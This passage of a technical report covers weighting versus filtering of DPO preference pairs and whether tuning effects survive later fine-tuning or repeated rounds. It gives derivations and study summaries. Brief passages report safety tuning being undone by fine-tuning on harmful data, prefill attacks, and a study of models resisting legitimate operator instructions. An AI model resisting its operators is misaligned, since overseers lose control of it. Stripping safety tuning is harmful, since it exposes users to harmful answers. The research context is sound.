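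Weights also require knowing which feature is misleading, while ties can reduce reliance on features that nobody has identified, as long as some ties happen to differ in them. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the researchers behind the method, makes the same argument when comparing ties with pairs built so that the better response scores lower on the misleading feature. Such pairs reduce the reliance more per example than ties do, but too many of them make the policy avoid the feature. Weights that are too large have the same effect. In the length example, raising the weight on pairs with a shorter chosen response from 4 to 10 makes the policy prefer short answers (calculated here).

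### Weighting or filtering?

As with classifiers, filtering out suspect pairs may have a more lasting effect than giving them a small weight. In the benchmark by Cho and colleagues, *ROPO*, which combines filtering with a loss designed for noisy labels, had an average win rate of 56.9% against plain DPO, compared with 49.8% for Dr. DPO, which weights pairs. ROPO's advantage could also come from its loss.

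Huang and colleagues tested filtering more directly, but didn't compare it with weights. They trained two models on the 40% of pairs that scored highest on their label-independent measure, and compared the results with training on a random 40%. The selected pairs raised win rates by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. In another experiment, 30,000 selected pairs gave better results than a full set of about 60,000, but many of the selected pairs came from newly written prompts, so that result doesn't show the effect of removing pairs alone.

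The case for weights over filtering is strongest when the filter makes many mistakes. With 20% of labels flipped, Luo and colleagues' method flagged about three correct labels for every two wrong ones, so removing the flagged pairs would have discarded more good data than bad. Unlike a deleted pair, one with a small weight can regain influence if the policy changes. Cho and colleagues add that filtering wastes information, because a reversed label still shows which response is better once corrected.

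A direct test would use the same score as a weight in one run and as a filter in another, with the same number of updates in both. It should also include a run that removes pairs at random, as *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) does when comparing filters for noisy preference pairs, to separate the benefit of choosing the right pairs from the effect of training on fewer pairs.

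## Does the effect last once training moves on?

No published experiment seems to have tuned copies of a model with different per-pair weights, given them the same further training, and tested whether the effect of the weights lasts. Indirect evidence comes from a derivation for linear models, experiments with other kinds of weights, and studies of how well tuning as a whole survives later training. It suggests that the effect can shrink, last or grow, depending largely on how much the later data have in common with the earlier pairs.

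### More training on the same pairs

In the linear theory, long training runs on the same separable pairs end up moving in the same direction whatever the weights. DPO still leaves a constant gap of about $\log w$ between margins, but only while the weights are applied.

Suppose two copies train on an isolated pair until rescaled time $s = 1$, one with a weight of 10 and the other with a weight of 1. Their margins are then 2.18 and 0.44. If both copies continue with a weight of 1 for a further time $u$, their margins satisfy $m + e^m = 11 + u$ and $m + e^m = 2 + u$. By $u = 100$ the margins are 4.67 and 4.58, so the gap has fallen from 1.73 to 0.09. The weight gave one copy a head start of nine units of training time, which matters less the longer training goes on. (This is a derivation, not a published result.)

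### Fine-tuning on other data

A linear model with a squared loss gives a simple prediction for new data. The derivation is this report's own, not a published result, but it starts from the update rule that Zhai and colleagues use.

Let the two copies' parameters differ by $\delta_0$ when the later training begins. Both copies then train on the same $n$ examples, with features $x_j$ and targets $y_j$. With learning rate $\eta$, one gradient step changes a copy's parameters $\theta$ to

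$$\theta - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_j x_j\,(x_j\cdot\theta - y_j).$$

Subtracting one copy's update from the other's cancels the targets, which leaves

$$\delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,\delta_t, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j x_j^\top .$$

Along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $h$, the difference shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta h$ per step. If $\eta h = 0.01$, 37% of it remains after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. With a learning rate ten times lower, 61% remains after 500 steps. In directions that the later data don't affect, $h = 0$ and the difference doesn't shrink.

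So how much of the difference between the copies survives depends on how much the later data overlap with the earlier data in feature space. Suppose the copies differ only in how far they moved along one pair's feature vector, and the later data cover a single direction, which training fits completely. Then 75% of the difference in that pair's margin survives if the cosine between the two directions is 0.5, and 19% survives if it is 0.9.

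The prediction is different when the later stage is DPO or IPO and each copy serves as its own reference policy, as is usual. A margin then measures change since the start of the new stage, so it starts at zero in both copies. In the linear approximation, both copies then receive identical updates, so the difference between them doesn't shrink in any direction. If both copies instead keep the original model as their reference, their existing difference counts toward the new margins, and IPO shrinks it as in the formula above.

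A difference can also go unnoticed until later training reveals it. Suppose the log-odds of a preferred response over its alternative are 6 in one copy and 8 in the other, so both copies choose it more than 99% of the time. If later training lowers both log-odds by 7, the first copy chooses it 27% of the time and the second 73%.

Real networks also change their features as they learn. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) analyze a two-layer linear network trained on three tasks in a row. As in the derivation, features survive if the third task's data never activate them. But a feature whose strength is zero when the second stage begins gets no gradient and stays at zero. The second stage can then learn only by changing features that the tasks share, and the third stage overwrites those. If preference tuning works this way,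 much of the effect of its per-example weights may be stored in shared features, which later training can overwrite.

Their experiments used language models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. One mixed some of the music text meant for the second stage into pretraining. Once the second stage had converged, models with and without this early exposure had nearly the same loss on music. After identical fine-tuning on chemistry text, though, the models with more early exposure had a lower loss on music. Some early exposure helped even when the total amount of music text was fixed. This experiment varied when the models saw the data, not how it was weighted, but it shows that a comparison made right after tuning can miss a difference that appears later.

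### Experiments with other kinds of weights

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, come closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets, with one weight for the loss on prompt tokens and another for response tokens. The usual method sets these weights to 0 and 1 respectively. They trained 35 versions of each model on each dataset, 525 in all, and then gave each version two epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback.

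Before DPO, the best weights for each combination raised the average score on five benchmarks by an average of 6.55% relative to the usual weights. After DPO, the same weights were still ahead by 2.44%. Choosing the best weights again after DPO gave a lead of 8.01%.

DPO may have erased less of the effect than the fall from 6.55% to 2.44% suggests. Choosing the best of 35 runs by their benchmark scores partly selects for luck, which doesn't carry over to the next stage. The 8.01% has the same problem.

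Individual results varied widely. For Llama 3 8B tuned on the Tülu dataset, the lead fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, even with the weights chosen again. For Mistral 7B tuned on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples, the lead rose from 1.3% to 27.2%, partly because DPO made the conventionally tuned model worse. The comparison also differs from one in which every pair has a positive weight, because a weight of zero on prompt tokens removes them from the loss.

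Choosing the mix of sources for pretraining also weights the data, but by whole source. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on nine such mixes before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses. It measures how well each model's confidence matched its performance. On commonsense questions, the correlation between the two stages was 0.73 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.54 for models with 1 billion. On natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), it was about −0.4 at both sizes, so mixes that did well before fine-tuning tended to do badly after it. But with nine mixes, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and only the 0.73 does among the eight the study reports.

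### How durable is tuning as a whole?

The other studies of later fine-tuning test whether the effects of tuning as a whole survive, without varying per-pair weights. They are only indirect evidence, because later training can undo a behavior in both copies of a model without making the copies more similar.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* covers one round of DPO followed by another. The table shows the average margin on the first objective's held-out pairs before and after training on the second objective. All margins are relative to the original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model.

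| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Margin before | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 14.07 | 16.93 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 0.62 | 1.23 |
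| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 5.33 | 13.11 |

Average margins fell by between 7% and 69% on two datasets and rose on the other two. The average can rise even when margins on some pairs fall, though. When the model was trained on helpfulness and then harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled, but the share of pairs with a positive margin fell from 67% to 57%.

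Changes also varied with how strongly the model preferred the chosen response after the first stage. When training on harmlessness followed training on helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the quarter of pairs with the strongest preferences lost the most. On UltraFeedback, that quarter gained the most. Heavily weighted pairs would tend to fall into that quarter, so a second objective could reduce or increase their lead.

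The second stage's gradients were nearly at right angles to those of the first objective, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. According to the study, direct conflict between the objectives therefore probably did not cause the forgetting. But these cosines were measured over 84 million trainable parameters, where two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude. The cosine of −0.007, from the run with the 69% loss, is about 60 times that size (calculated here), so it could still reflect a real conflict that adds up over many steps.

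Later training on harmless-looking data can also undo tuning. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to avoid self-interested misbehavior in simulated scenarios. One had received only supervised fine-tuning on suitable responses, and the other had first trained on synthetic documents about the desired outlook. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained both on the same generic examples, with answers written by Qwen itself. At its worst point, the version with only fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement over the base model, compared with 39% for the other. Each figure comes from a single run. The same experiment with two sets of per-pair weights in place of the two training recipes would be the missing test of whether the weights' effect lasts.

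Deliberately harmful data work much faster. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests and answers. On a separate test set, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Their explanation is that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. In an untuned Llama 2 model, starting the answer with a refusal phrase cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A per-pair weight multiplies the loss on whole responses, so extra weight on refusals may mainly make the same opening tokens more likely.

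The order of training may affect whether the effect lasts. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests DPO with a staged curriculum, which resembles changing the example weights during training. Across three models, the curriculum suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. At token positions 20 to 100, the average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The curriculum-trained models also better resisted attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, but these attacks don't test whether the effect survives further fine-tuning.

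*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior because pretraining uses far more data. The team tuned Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe or positive text, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models tuned on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores dropped faster and ended up lower. Scores also dropped faster in larger models and models with more pretraining.

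The faster reversion with larger datasets in this experiment doesn't show that heavily weighted behaviors also revert faster, because those datasets contained new examples, while a weight is equivalent to extra copies of the same example. In the linear derivation, a difference between two copies of the model along any one direction never changes sign if the learning rate is small. Their order could reverse only if the difference between them had opposing components that faded at different speeds.

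Ji and colleagues also compared checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the closest pair of losses was 0.1719 and 0.1721. This is consistent with a pull toward the pretrained model, but a simpler explanation could be that the later checkpoint had already trained on all of the earlier one's data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on their theory and attributes the reversion especially to later examples with large gradients, whose targets differ most from the tuned model's predictions.

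How much a model forgets also depends on the settings of the later training. According to *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), pushing for the last gains on a new task can cause severe forgetting, and searching for settings that also preserve old abilities makes ordinary supervised fine-tuning much more competitive with a method designed to forget less. Later training does not always weaken a tuned behavior. In *Alignment Inertia* (2026), which examines cases where models resist legitimate instructions from the operator of a service, further fine-tuning increased this resistance in some conditions.

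### Repeated rounds

Developers can also collect new pairs from the tuned model, tune on those, and repeat. A small difference after the first round then affects the data for the next. Chen and colleagues model this process by applying IPO's one-shot optimum again and again to a single prompt:

$$\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha} \odot \exp(\tilde\beta P\mu_t), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0 .$$

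As before, $P$ holds the preference probabilities and $\tilde\beta$ is the reciprocal of DPO's $\beta$. The number $\alpha$ sets how closely the reference policy follows the current policy, from 0 for a fixed reference to 1 for a reference replaced with the current policy every round. The number $\lambda$ is the share of responses that come from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed distribution $\pi_0$.

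With two responses, $\alpha$ alone determines how long an early difference lasts. Suppose judges prefer the first response 60% of the time, $\tilde\beta = 10$, and the original reference policy is uniform. Each round then multiplies the log-odds of the first response by $\alpha$ and adds 1. If the weights in the first round raised the log-odds by 2, an extra $2\alpha^t$ remains after $t$ more rounds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that is 0.002 after ten rounds, and the policy settles at 88% for the first response with or without the early weights. With $\alpha = 1$, the extra 2 never fades, but the log-odds grow by 1 per round, so the policy soon gives the first response almost every time anyway. (This example is a calculation made here.)

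For any preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that the process converges to the same policy from every starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{\tilde\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\big\|_2 < 1,$$

where the norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Any early tilt in the policy then disappears. Developers can meet the condition by anchoring the reference policy to a fixed model, using fewer of the current policy's own responses, or making smaller updates.

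Preferences that form a cycle can amplify a tilt instead. For a three-response cycle in which each preference has probability $\tfrac12 + a$, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_0$ both uniform, the uniform policy is unstable when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\tilde\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1 .$$

Near the uniform policy, each round multiplies a small tilt by the square root of the left side. With $a = 0.3$ and $\tilde\beta\lambda = 4$, the left side is 1.29 for $\alpha = 0.9$, so a tilt doubles every five or six rounds. For $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 0.73, so about a fifth of the tilt remains after ten rounds (calculated here). A growing tilt also moves around the cycle, so the response that gained from the weights at first doesn't keep its lead.

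Consistent preferences can lead to collapse, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response. For a strict form of strongly transitive preferences, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to always giving the best response when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha < 1$, it gets closer to doing so as $\tilde\beta\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ grows. An early tilt can affect how fast the policy collapses but not which response it collapses to.

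A more general result can be derived from the update rule: when $\alpha < 1$, an early tilt can never change where the process settles. Suppose two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ both stayed the same from one round to the next. Take the difference between their two equations, multiply it by $\pi - \pi'$, and sum over responses. The preference terms cancel because $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$, which leaves

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_i (\log\pi_i - \log\pi'_i)(\pi_i - \pi'_i) = 0 .$$

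Each term is positive unless $\pi_i = \pi'_i$, so the two policies must be the same. So in this model, one round of weighting can have a lasting effect only if the policy never settles.

Chen and colleagues also ran the process for 3,000 rounds on preference matrices built from HelpSteer. Raising $\alpha$ or $\tilde\beta\lambda$ made the swings larger on average when preferences were cyclic and drove the policy toward a single response when they were strongly transitive. The researchers computed each round's best policy exactly and didn't train a language model. In real pipelines, a round may stop well short of that policy, and developers may run only a few rounds.

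Reapplying the weights in every round can have a much larger effect. In the two-response example, suppose label-dependent weights add $c$ to the log-odds each round. The total shift approaches $c/(1-\alpha)$, so with $\alpha = 0.9$, adding 0.2 per round produces a total shift that approaches 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the shift grows without limit. This is again a derivation.
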